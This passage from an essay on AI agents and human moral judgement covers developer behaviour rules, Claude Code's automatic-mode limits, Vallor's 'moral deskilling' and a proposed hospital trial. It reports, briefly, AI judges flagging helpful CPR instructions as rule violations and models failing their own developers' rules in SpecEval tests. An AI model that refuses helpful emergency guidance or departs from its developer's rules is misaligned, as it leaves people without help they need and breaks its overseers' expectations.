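Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour, some of which concern choices that belong to the user. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that told models to try to prevent imminent harm without being judgemental or "prescriptive about the solution". Under this rule, the model should suggest precautions and let the person decide what to do.

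That rule shows how hard it can be to help someone while leaving the choice to them. When several models explained how to perform CPR, the AI judges marked this as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the rule's wording too closely and missed its purpose. Someone choosing between two cancer treatments may want only the facts, but someone trying to save a dying relative wants instructions.

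Models don't always follow their developers' rules. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether each company's models satisfied its own rules, according to a judge from the same company. The scores were about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models and rules are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

The limits on Claude Code's automatic mode are more concrete. The mode is meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so anyone who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. These limits reserve dangerous actions for people. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is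 ambiguous, which is more relevant to the interpreters, provided that the agent sees "cut costs" as ambiguous.

### Whether judgement fades

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that technology could cause "moral deskilling". On her account, people become good at moral judgement partly by practising it. They make a decision, see how it affects someone, and learn what they overlooked. If machines make those decisions instead, people may lose the skill or never acquire it. Vallor also thought technology could improve moral skills if people designed and used it for that purpose.

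Vallor's view extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators, whose skills fade while they watch a machine, to moral judgement. Losing moral judgement could do more damage, because a manager needs it to set an agent's goal and judge its plan even when the agent works perfectly, whereas an operator's lost skills matter when the machine fails. Wiener warned people not to expect machines to let them rest from thinking, and on Vallor's view a long enough rest would leave them less able to think when they had to.

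There is some evidence that professional skills can fade when people work with AI. A 2025 study in Poland compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced software that highlights growths that may become cancer. After the software was introduced, the doctors found such growths in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it.

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the difference. The result also concerns examinations done without the software, so patients as a whole could still be better off if doctors use it most of the time and find more growths with it. Spotting a growth is mainly a perceptual skill, and a doctor might get worse at it while remaining just as good at deciding whether a frail 85-year-old should have the examination.

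Evidence about thinking more generally is weaker. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. But putting less effort into a task doesn't mean someone has become less able to do it. The testers who approved dangerous commands after 50 requests, for example, had probably stopped paying attention and might have recovered after a break.

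The reply to Vallor is that delegation can free people for the decisions that matter. If the cost review takes the manager five hours instead of 40, she could spend ten of the hours saved asking nurses and patients about the evening clinic, and would then probably judge the plan better than before. Much of the old work was adding up invoices, which gave her little practice in moral judgement.

This reply is good if she uses the time that way. The hospital might instead give her eight departments to review in the same 40 hours, five hours for each. At OpenAI, a growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once, and by August 2026 the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. This suggests that people put at least some of the attention they save into supervising more agents, though that may be an excellent use of a researcher's time.

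Anthropic's data on expertise gives some support to both sides. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice met Anthropic's strictest measure of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Each message from an expert user also led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. So knowing the subject still matters a great deal, and agents let people who know it do more. But the experts probably learned much of what they know by doing work that agents now do. For example, a manager who has run an evening clinic knows that it is full of people who can't leave work during the day, but a successor who has seen only the clinic's accounts may not know this.

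### How to find out

A trial could test both claims. Several hospitals could randomly assign 150 new managers to review budgets in one of three ways for a year. The first group would review them by hand, the second would approve an agent's finished plans, and the third would use an agent that brought them the value choices as they came up. Afterwards, all the managers would review the same new budgets without an agent. Researchers would plant problems in these budgets, such as a saving that leaves some patients unable to understand their doctor.

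If Vallor is right, the second group should notice fewer of these problems than the first. If delegation frees people to practise judgement, the third group should notice at least as many as the first, and perhaps more, because they would have faced more such choices per hour. The researchers should also record what the managers did with the time they saved. A parallel trial with experienced managers would help to distinguish losing an old skill from failing to learn a new one.

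Scoring would be difficult because people disagree about whether the clinic should close. The researchers could still record whether a manager noticed who would be affected and whether she consulted them. People who didn't know which group she was in, including some patients, could judge her reasons.

A year may also be too short to show a loss of judgement. Someone who has already learned to judge such plans may keep the ability for a long time, and the serious loss would come when the people training new managers had never done a review themselves. Hospitals could check for this by having every manager do one review a year by hand and comparing the results over a decade. This would take each manager about 40 hours a year and give them some of the practice Vallor thought they needed.
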